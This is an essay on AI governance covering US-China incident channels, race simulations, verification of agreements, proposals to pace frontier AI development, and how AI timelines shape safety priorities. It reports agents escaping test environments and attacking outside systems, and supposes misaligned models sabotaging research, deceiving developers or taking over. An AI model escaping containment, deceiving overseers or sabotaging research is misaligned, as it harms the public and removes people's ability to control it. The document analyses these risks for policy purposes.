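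But a hotline works only if somebody answers. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls to Beijing went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. One existing line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the problem is deeper because neither country has an institution with clear authority over frontier AI. China has at least eight bodies with a stake in the subject. An official who answers a call may therefore not know which colleagues to contact.

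Rivals can also share research when each is safer if the other has the results. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings commentary, suggests cooperating on cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. Both governments would like to keep terrorists from using a chatbot to make a pathogen, and neither loses anything if the other's filters work better. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda, and they want a modest exchange of technical practices rather than something like an arms-control treaty.

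That limit is sensible for a first meeting, but a dialogue that never goes further would do little about a race. Verification is a promising subject for joint work, because a device that proves what a chip is doing is useful only if both sides trust it. Joint work on alignment is less straightforward, because a method that makes models more reliable may also make them more useful to an army. Officials will therefore worry about the same capability spillover that concerns safety researchers.

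### What 43 games suggested

Nobody has observed a complete race to transformative AI, so some researchers simulate one through role-play. In the tabletop game "Intelligence Rising", players act as governments and AI companies over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of the game's three lead facilitators after 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

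Companies in the games usually raced, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. American and Chinese companies sided with their own governments. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed a single winner. When one side was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it. Players did reach agreements, usually because a government imposed cooperation, but trust was hard to secure and deception was common. The facilitators list theft of models or algorithmic secrets among the most common events. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between actors with strong reasons to compete.

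These findings are a weak basis for prediction. The facilitators set up a game about a race, so players were likely to race. The findings rest on what three people remembered and thought important, although an independent specialist conducted structured interviews with them. One purpose of the game is also to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The 43 games shared a design, so they are closer to repeated runs of one experiment than to 43 separate pieces of evidence. Players risk nothing by starting a war and may start one because the session is nearly over. Real leaders could be more cautious, or more reckless if they think the danger is exaggerated.

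The games are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. Somebody designing an agreement could have experienced players try to break it and see which clause fails first. The facilitators came away more worried about a war over AI. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" a race as long as an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, which counts as a fall in enmity in the race model. They came to see guarantees of autonomy, for both democratic and non-democratic governments, as critical to success.

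### Cheating, lost advantage and entrenched power

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections. People who doubt that China or the United States would honour an AI agreement can cite this precedent, which is a good reason to reject any agreement that relies on promises.

The risk of cheating is a weaker objection to an agreement with verification, which only has to catch dangerous violations before they succeed. Suppose inspectors and spies together have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project. A project that needs six months has a 53 percent chance of finishing undetected, while one that needs two years has only an 8 percent chance. Limits on chips help mostly by making cheating slow. The case for an agreement is therefore strong while powerful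 AI needs huge data centres, and it gets weaker as algorithms improve. Discovery also has to lead to a response, and a government that has built its economy around the agreement may prefer not to look closely.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead in AI. How much the US would lose depends on how hard alignment is. If whoever builds superintelligence first is likely to lose control of it, being first has no value, and the US would lose only the ordinary profits and military uses of better AI. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, the lead could be very valuable, and some people base their whole strategy on keeping it. A deal can fail even if only one of the two governments thinks alignment is easy, because that government sees the 8 in the prisoner's dilemma where the other sees a 5.

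Cooperation can also entrench whoever is already powerful. Critics of the antitrust exemption fear this, though a slowdown that binds only the companies that sign it would help newcomers catch up. The danger comes from rules that also bind newcomers, such as requirements for audits that only large companies can afford. A government can reduce this danger by setting the rules itself and applying them only to the largest training runs.

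The problem is more serious between countries. The draft agreement would give two governments a leading say over the world's computing power, as well as authority to question researchers and supervise any group of more than 16 advanced chips. Scher and colleagues admit that this creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but think the present course has more. They may be right, since an unchecked race could leave one company or one army in control of superintelligence. Still, a faction that captured the monitoring system could use it to suppress rivals. The halt may last decades, so it needs rules for how it ends and for who can remove the people running it.

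### The nuclear comparison

Supporters of an agreement often point to nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has not stopped every country that wanted a bomb, but far fewer have one than many experts expected in the 1960s. Every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can keep track of both because they are scarce and hard to produce. Advanced AI chips are also scarce and hard to produce, and frontier training needs them, at least for now.

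However, the same chips can train better models as algorithms improve, whereas uranium does not become more explosive. Unlike a stolen warhead, a stolen model can be copied and run wherever there are enough chips. Private companies also own most AI chips and earn money from them, while governments own most weapons-grade uranium, which has few civilian uses. An agreement would therefore face opposition from businesses that had no equivalent in 1968.

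A ban on superintelligence would have one advantage over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it would apply to the United States and China as well as to other countries. The treaty asked most countries to give up a weapon that five were allowed to keep, and other governments have resented this ever since. But the diplomats of 1968 had lived through the Cuban missile crisis, and the treaty still came 23 years after the first bomb.

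## Slowing AI development to gain time

Agreements between governments can take decades, and hardly anyone who works on AI risk expects to have that long. Many of them therefore want to slow AI development itself. Since the summer of 2026 they have called this pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. The argument depends on four claims:

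1. More time before AI reaches dangerous capabilities lowers the risk.
2. People will use the time well.
3. The method delays the capabilities themselves, not only the products.
4. Less careful rivals do not overtake in the meantime.

More time does not always help. According to Dario Amodei, models in 2023 were still too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Three extra months do nothing for safety if a company spends them refining its next training run. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it also moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). This at least suggests that it meant to use the time for safety.

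The third claim weakens the case for pausing only product releases. A company can use an unreleased model in its own research, so such a pause may not delay anything dangerous. It could even speed up that research by freeing chips that would have served customers.

### Why a later month may be worth more

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) argues that the most valuable time comes late in takeoff, when AI systems do most of the research. Moving too fast is riskier then, and the systems are capable enough to help with alignment and governance. Suppose a safety team does one unit of work a month today and will do five with the AI assistants available just before the critical stage. A month gained then is worth five gained now, as long as the company lets the team use the assistants and someone can check the assistants' work. The assistants would also speed up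 capabilities research, so the rules for a slowdown have to restrict it.

The AI Futures Project supposes that at full speed AI takes 1.5 years to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of irreversible takeover. It supposes that good regulation could cut that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If regulation made this transition a year longer, each month of delay would remove about three percentage points of risk, or 30,000 microdooms. The group offers these numbers only as an example. Someone who puts takeover risk at 5 percent would get a far smaller value.

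Waiting for the best moment is risky, though. By the time everyone agrees that AI has automated coding, the technology may have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind. Slowing down earlier also lets auditors practise and gives companies time to protect their models from theft. In August the group's members disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should begin at once. By 10 November, Lifland wanted companies to begin as soon as possible (*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, 2026).

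Cotra (2026) suggests in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that many people who worry less about AI expect a slow takeoff. They may think powerful AI is very near but will take a long time to transform the physical world. If they are right, society will have years to react even if no one slows AI development, so an extra month is worth much less.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's proposals

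On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A day later, the letter had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

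An essay on the blog Noahpinion identifies three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. Someone who doubts the first claim can still support the letter, because the option does little harm if it goes unused. The think tank IFP took this approach in its response and recommended, among other things, that American officials use their AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

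In September Amodei went further and asked for an immediate slowdown, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

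His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have. Companies in democracies would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Democracies would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. According to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down.

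In the November essay, Amodei turned this into an outline for a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block training, internal use, or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The speed limit is a waiting period during which nobody may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. The waiting period is meant to stop AI systems from building their successors unsupervised, which Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement.

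### What the companies did

Anthropic took some of these steps before any law required them. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main purposes were to secure the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research.

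OpenAI paused because its agents had escaped their test environments over the summer and got into Hugging Face and other outside systems, as Parrack (2026) recounts in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Parrack estimates that forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release have delayed the company by weeks to months, and argues that if a steadier pace would have avoided them, the company might have lost no time by adopting it. That is possible, but a company that goes slowly can have accidents too, and nobody knows how many of OpenAI's came from haste.

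### Four ways to slow down

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, so opponents attack measures its supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits it wouldn't bring. Most proposals use one of four methods.

| Method | What a company must not do | What it may still do | How it might get round the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Improve frontier models, including unreleased ones | Serve existing models to customers | Stockpile training data beforehand |
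| Waiting period | Use a new model to improve later ones until a set time has passed | Train new models, and do research with older ones | Make many small upgrades that each seem too minor to count |
| Compute cap | Spend more than a set share of its computing power on capabilities research | Serve customers and study safety | Label capabilities research as safety research |
| Safety-evidence rule | Train or use a model without adequate evidence that it is safe | Go as fast as the evidence allows | Press the assessors for a lenient judgement |

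A pause is the easiest kind of slowdown to check. The government could, for example, require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers rather than develop new models. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order this today with hardly any preparation, though it is unclear which existing law would allow it. The group sees a pause as a stopgap. During a pause, safety researchers would have today's models to study, which they have barely begun to understand but which may differ from the dangerous ones.

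A waiting period lets AI research continue but temporarily bars developers from using each new model for it. The August proposal was stricter than Amodei's and would have allowed only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Customers might then get a model before its developer used it for research, which would give the public more warning. The wait would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself. Because the wait has the most effect when progress is fast, people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object.

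*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) is the most detailed proposal for a compute cap. In its example, a company that spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities research is capped at 15 percent. The company would log every job its chips run, classify each as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In a supplement, Dean and Larsen argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

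Lifland thinks nearly every method of slowing AI development requires keeping track of chips. Without this, a company under a waiting period could run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

A cap set as a fixed share of a company's computing power loosens as the total grows. If the total grows 2.8-fold a year, 15 percent of it will exceed today's 64 percent after about 17 months. Better methods would also weaken the cap. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 improvements used to train two well-known models and concluded that limits on computing power alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. A fixed share also gains most of its time early, when capabilities are low and the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is worth least.

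A safety-evidence rule would limit the risk from a company's AI development instead of its speed. Outside assessors would estimate how much risk the company's plans create, and the government would set a maximum. A company could then go faster by adopting a safer design or withdrawing a model that had tried to deceive its developers. Under a compute cap, neither step would raise the company's limit. In the AI Futures Project's example, three companies are each allowed about a 1 percent risk of AI takeover per month. The chance of no takeover after 17 months would be 0.97¹⁷, or about 60 percent. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

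Nobody can yet measure takeover risk well enough to tell 1 percent from 3 percent. A company would press for the lower figure, and a government could use the higher one to punish a company it disliked. In August the group still considered a rule based on takeover risk ideal, if someone could run it competently. By December it argued that such a rule was the wrong way to pace AI development for now, and it preferred compute caps. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

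### How much time each method gains

On 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei's second essay, Lifland published estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. They measure delays to two milestones, AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The last row of the table comes from Larsen and Dean, who measured the delay to an "intelligence explosion".

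| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | |
| Compute cap of 15 percent from January 2027 | About a year, for an intelligence explosion | |

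All the figures for waiting periods and the pretraining delay are medians. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer waiting period are highly uncertain. He also calls it generous to assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would probably gain less time. The 14-day figures depend on the rule staying in force throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

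*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the same group's model, which found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. This isn't independent confirmation, because any error in the model would affect both runs.

They explain that waiting gains so little time because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. While progress is slow, a two-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one. Once AI is improving itself quickly, two months can be a large gap, and the delays add up because every new model has to wait. The second milestone therefore slips further than the first.

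Anthropic's six-week delay happens once, to one stage of one model. Meanwhile, its researchers keep improving algorithms, running experiments and using the models they have. They lose only the extra help the new model would have given them. If it would have made their research 7 percent faster, getting it 42 days late loses them 7 percent of 42 days, or about three days of progress. They recover some of that because the later run can use better data and methods. Lifland thinks the modeling slightly underestimates the delay, but a small correction would still leave it far short of six weeks.

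Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He could be right about Anthropic's position in the race, and Lifland could also be right that the delay postpones the point when anyone reaches dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. A delay can therefore set the company back a lot while barely postponing the danger. Still, if each month of delay really lowers the risk by three percentage points, even two days would remove about 2,000 microdooms, far more than any estimate for a single career. The six weeks may reduce the risk further if Anthropic uses them to prevent the theft of its next model.

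#### What the model assumes

The model tracks "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently algorithms use it, and estimates how much is needed for each level of automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they now prefer to estimate the requirement for automated coding from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double and extend the trend. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today, the next three doublings would make them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. Their older method relied on the length of tasks that AI can complete, and it was unclear what length, if any, corresponded to full automation.

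The model also assumes that computing power grows on a fixed schedule and that AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, improves quickly. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes one part of this, so that AI learns much more slowly to judge whether a good score in an experiment reflects anything useful in the real world. This moves the forecast for the second milestone from June 2027 to February 2029.

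That 20-month shift is several times larger than the delay from any of the waiting periods. An error in the arrival date need not cause an equal error in the delay, because the forecasts with and without the rule would shift together. But if AI improves itself more slowly than the group expects, a waiting period will also gain less time. The figures are more useful for comparing methods than for planning around specific dates. Delaying one pretraining run would matter more than a waiting period for every new system only under a very different model.

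### Domestic pacing or an international deal

The AI Futures Project supports most of Amodei's legislative outline, including a waiting period, though it wants a longer one. They disagree more about what the time is for. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research.

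The group therefore recommends that the United States instead begin by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown such as the group's own Plan A. American companies would resume only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government tried to slow China down.

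Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, also wants a pause until alignment and security have greatly improved. He thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Amodei's speed limit looks too weak even by his own estimate of the time needed. He hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, but Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days is only about a third of a year. Amodei could answer that an agency may lengthen the wait and that the other principles would slow companies further. A compute cap might gain the full year, but Larsen and Dean think even that would most likely fail to prevent a takeover. They want governments to spend the year setting up something more durable.

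Domestic rules could provide one extra year for alignment work, but not ten, because other countries will not wait. A pause followed by talks makes more sense to someone who thinks alignment will take ten years, but it gives up part of the American lead before anyone knows whether China will agree. Domestic pacing keeps more of the lead, though it may leave too little time for talks if progress is as fast as the AI Futures Project expects.

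### Competition with China

Critics of a slowdown fear that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capabilities at about 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted development. Much of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and from algorithms that American companies discovered, so Chinese developers have less to copy when those companies slow down.

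A slowdown would use up the lead more gradually than a halt. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. If the Chinese company spends 64 percent of its chips on capabilities research, the American one can match it with about 18 percent of its own. If the American company's share were capped at 15 percent, its research would be about a tenth slower than the Chinese company's.

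This assumes that export controls hold and that China doesn't pool its chips in one project while American companies compete with one another. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Amodei's essay, agrees with him that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Theft could matter more than how fast the United States or China does research. If Chinese spies can copy a model soon after an American company trains it, faster American development just gives China a better model sooner. Slowing down could then protect the American lead, but only if companies use the time to improve security. This argument for slowing down is good while security is weak but becomes less persuasive as security improves, because the United States then has a larger lead to lose.

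### Lost benefits

Delay also postpones cures and other benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay would mean 500,000 more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a month's delay would be expected to prevent more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points, or 60 microdooms.

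That is a low bar for anyone who accepts the figures in the AI Futures Project's example, and it doesn't count future generations. Someone who thinks companies will waste the month, or that the danger is remote, may still conclude that delay does more harm than good. The harm also depends on the method. A compute cap leaves more chips for serving existing models to hospitals and scientists, while a rule that stops releases withholds a finished model from them. Any method that works would delay both the cures and the abundant robotic labour that the essay on Noahpinion mentions.

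### Sudden catch-up after a pause

A long halt could make AI development more dangerous once it resumes. Factories would keep producing chips, so if computing power grew 2.8-fold a year, companies that resumed after two years would have nearly eight times as much. They could use it all at once and skip the intermediate systems that would have given researchers some warning. The AI Futures Project calls this unused potential "dry tinder". Leicht thinks halting and then resuming in a worse position looks like a blunder, and that adjusting the speed of development makes more sense.

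Governments could reduce this danger by limiting chip production during the halt or by lifting the restrictions in stages. If the agreement collapsed, however, the restrictions would end all at once, so *AI 2040* proposes that the parties be able to destroy one another's AI chips. The danger is smaller with a waiting period or a moderate cap, because companies keep training new models and researchers keep studying them. A short pause also leaves less unused computing power, but it gains less time.

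### Regulatory capture

Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. A slowdown could suit a leading company, which might spend less on research and sell its existing models for longer. A compute cap would also push companies to use more of their chips to serve paying customers.

Some details of Amodei's proposal suggest that it isn't meant to protect the industry. An industry that wanted protection would usually ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits if it complied. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A waiting period on new frontier models would also burden the leaders more than a newcomer still catching up.

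Companies can lobby over any rule that depends on assessors' judgement for as long as the rule lasts. With a compute cap, they would lobby mainly over the percentage and over what counts as capabilities research. The AI Futures Project adds that cheating on a cap is easier to expose than a biased risk assessment, because an auditor can count the hours that chips spent on forbidden work.

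## How priorities change with AI timelines

The value of almost all work on AI risk, including delaying dangerous AI by a month, depends on when that AI would otherwise arrive. An audit of next month's model takes weeks, while a new field of research may take decades to influence anyone. Someone choosing between them needs a view on timelines, but the year they think most likely is not always the best one to plan for.

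### Leverage

Leverage is the expected effect of one's effort if a particular timeline scenario comes true. Effort should go where leverage multiplied by the scenario's probability is highest. Suppose a researcher gives a 40 percent chance that AI automates AI research by 2027 and a 20 percent chance that this happens around 2035. One project would avert 30 microdooms, but only in the early scenario, and another would avert 90, but only in the later one. The first has an expected effect of 0.4 × 30 = 12 microdooms and the second 0.2 × 90 = 18, so the researcher should choose the second project even though they think its scenario is half as likely.

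Most projects help a little in several timeline scenarios, so a full estimate of a project's value multiplies each scenario's probability by the project's leverage in that scenario, then adds up the results. Leverage falls as more people prepare for the same scenario, so a community should spread its people across scenarios even if one has the highest product of probability and leverage today.

### Two kinds of impact

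Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably do it, in a world much like the present one, and takeoff will be fast. By 2035 China might be ahead, and governments and businesses will have had years to get used to AI. By 2045 the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower. The note then separates two ways of improving the long-term future:

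*Takeover impact* = reduction in the probability of AI takeover × value of a future without takeover

*Trajectory impact* = increase in the value of a future without takeover × probability of avoiding takeover

Alignment research mostly lowers the chance of AI takeover, while work to prevent a coup by people who control AI raises the value of a future without takeover. In an invented example, the chance of takeover is 30 percent and a future without takeover is worth 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable. Cutting the chance of takeover by two percentage points gains 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010. Raising the value of a future without takeover from 0.50 to 0.52 gains 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014, where 0.7 is the chance of avoiding takeover.

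People who want to focus on short timelines usually argue that AI takeover is more likely in that case and that fewer people will have worked on preventing it. Both arguments are about how much the work reduces the risk. They leave out how good the future would be if takeover were avoided, which also determines how much the work is worth.

### What avoiding takeover is worth in 2027, 2035 and 2045

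Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated that second half. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible, and that four things have to go right over the next century or so. This table gives their estimates, each conditional on no AI takeover and on the rows above it. The products are recalculated from those percentages.

| | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
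|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They think their values through and bargain well with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
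| **Product** | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Both authors rate 2035 highest, and Mia's reasoning for the first row helps explain why. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85 percent chance of a decisive lead, with a 22 percent risk of a coup if it gets one. She gives China a 10 percent chance, with a risk of about 50 percent that a tiny group ends up in control in that case. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24 percent. By 2035, she expects American institutions to have had time to prepare and the coup risk there to fall to 10 percent, but China's chance of a decisive lead rises to 30 percent. The total is then about 21 percent. By 2045, China's chance is 50 percent, which outweighs any further American progress.

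Mia's published estimates imply that a future without takeover is worth 29 percent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, and Will's imply 54 percent more. If a team thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, it should prefer to prepare for 2027 only if it could cut the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. If it thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely, 0.65 to 0.77 points would be enough.

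Mia's result for 2045 is published as 0.14, but her four factors multiply to about 0.157. With the corrected figure, preparing for 2045 instead of 2035 would need a risk reduction about 75 percent larger to be worthwhile, rather than 93 percent larger. Her ranking of the three dates doesn't change.

The guesses behind the percentages matter much more than the arithmetic. Mia calls her numbers for three of the four rows "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure of the last row. Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two rows. If those two rows were the same in every year, 2035 would be worth only 4 to 6 percent more than 2027, and almost any advantage in reducing risk would be enough to favour 2027. That is roughly the position of someone who thinks a free and surviving civilisation is already most of what matters. Forethought stands by the method more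 than the result, and concedes that estimates made on a different day could easily have ranked 2027 first.

Its advice also depends on the type of work. People who already know the field and can start today should concentrate on shorter timelines if they want to prevent takeover, because few such people will be available if there is little time left. Funders should lean towards 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. For work on trajectory impact, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for 2045. Takeover is less likely on longer timelines, so an improvement to the future has a better chance of mattering. It is less clear whether people could improve the future by more, since they would understand the problem better but would probably have lost influence. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies, and they would find it harder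 to advise a government project, let alone a Chinese one.

### Reasons to act as if time is short

The first argument for prioritizing short-timeline scenarios is that they are more neglected. If transformative AI arrives in two years, most of the people who will work on its risks beforehand are already doing so, and each person's work matters more. If it arrives in twenty, governments and universities will have had time to bring many more people into the field.

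Short timelines are also easier to plan for. Somebody preparing for 2027 knows roughly which companies matter, how their models work and who is president. Somebody preparing for 2035 has to guess at all of these, so a detailed plan could be obsolete before anybody needs it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is less than ten years old, and companies that lead now may have gone bankrupt by 2035.

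Another argument for preparing for short timelines is option value, the benefit of being able to change one's mind later. Someone who wrongly prepares for 2027 can start longer projects in 2028, but someone who prepares for 2035 gets no second chance if the timeline turns out to be shorter. This argument is persuasive for work that loses little by waiting. It fails for work that has to start early, and for people who could act quickly only by doing something hard to reverse, such as leaving a degree or publicly attacking a government they will need later.

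People who are fairly optimistic have another reason to focus on early arrival. Someone might give early arrival a 30 percent chance, with a 20 percent risk of takeover, and late arrival a 70 percent chance, with a 2 percent risk. The early scenario then contributes 6 percentage points of takeover risk and the late one 1.4, so more than 80 percent of the risk comes from the scenario this person thinks is less likely.

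### Reasons to prepare for more time

The money and people available for AI safety can compound over time. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates it would be 2 to 6 times its 2027 size in 2035, and 6 to 55 times in 2045. The upper end is not a realistic forecast, because movements lose money and members or drift from their purpose. Other people's spending would grow too, which lowers the value of each extra dollar. But for a project that recruits others, an early start may still be very valuable.

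Some work also has to happen in sequence. A student cannot supervise doctoral students before finishing a doctorate, and a state legislator has to win several elections before becoming a senator. Ten times the money will not make these steps ten times faster. If AI arrives late, the people best placed to help will be those who started before the work was urgent, so the advice to do short-term work now and long-term work later is wrong here.

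Strong pessimists add an argument they call "playing to your outs". A card player who is almost certain to lose should play as if the one card that can save them will come, because no other play can win. Similarly, someone who thinks humanity has a 2 percent chance of survival if AI arrives early and a 40 percent chance if it arrives late should prepare mainly for late arrival. On the logistic success curve, the same improvement in the odds raises the chance of survival about twelve times as much in the late scenario.

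The optimist in the earlier example gets the opposite answer from the same curve. With success at 80 percent in the early scenario and 98 percent in the late one, an equal improvement does about eight times as much good in the early one. So "act now, because that is where the danger is" and "play to your outs" are both advice to work where the outcome is least settled. The pessimist's main risk is being overconfident. If there is even a one-in-four chance that the early odds are really fifty-fifty, the advantage of working on the late scenario shrinks from twelvefold to threefold.

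The argument that current leaders will not listen also favors focusing on longer timelines. Someone who expects the present American administration to reject every safety rule can do more if advanced AI arrives after another administration takes office. This reasoning needs updating as politics changes, and it does not apply to work inside companies.

### Broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows which scenario is coming, and that people should stop choosing between "short" and "long" timelines. Informed people disagree widely, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are mistaken. Many experts also have very broad distributions themselves. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is well known for short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top experts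 at virtually all cognitive tasks. His 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away.

A single year is a poor summary of a probability distribution over arrival dates. Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later. On those numbers, a plan that assumed arrival in the most likely term had a 65 percent chance of being wrong.

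Ord uses his own books as an example. He nearly did not write *The Precipice*, about threats to humanity's survival, because he feared AI would arrive first. Many people have since told him that it led them to work on those threats. Afterwards he thought there was no time for another book. He now estimates that a book takes about five years, from planning it to influencing enough readers. He gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within those five years, so a new book would keep 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. When a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

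The 80 percent is probably too high, since it assumes a book would be just as useful if it took effect a month before transformative AI as it would be thirty years before. Ord also notes that AI safety work done now may deserve extra weight because the field is more neglected than it will be later. But he is right that people often dismiss five-year projects because AI *could* come sooner, when they should multiply the project's value by the chance that it won't.

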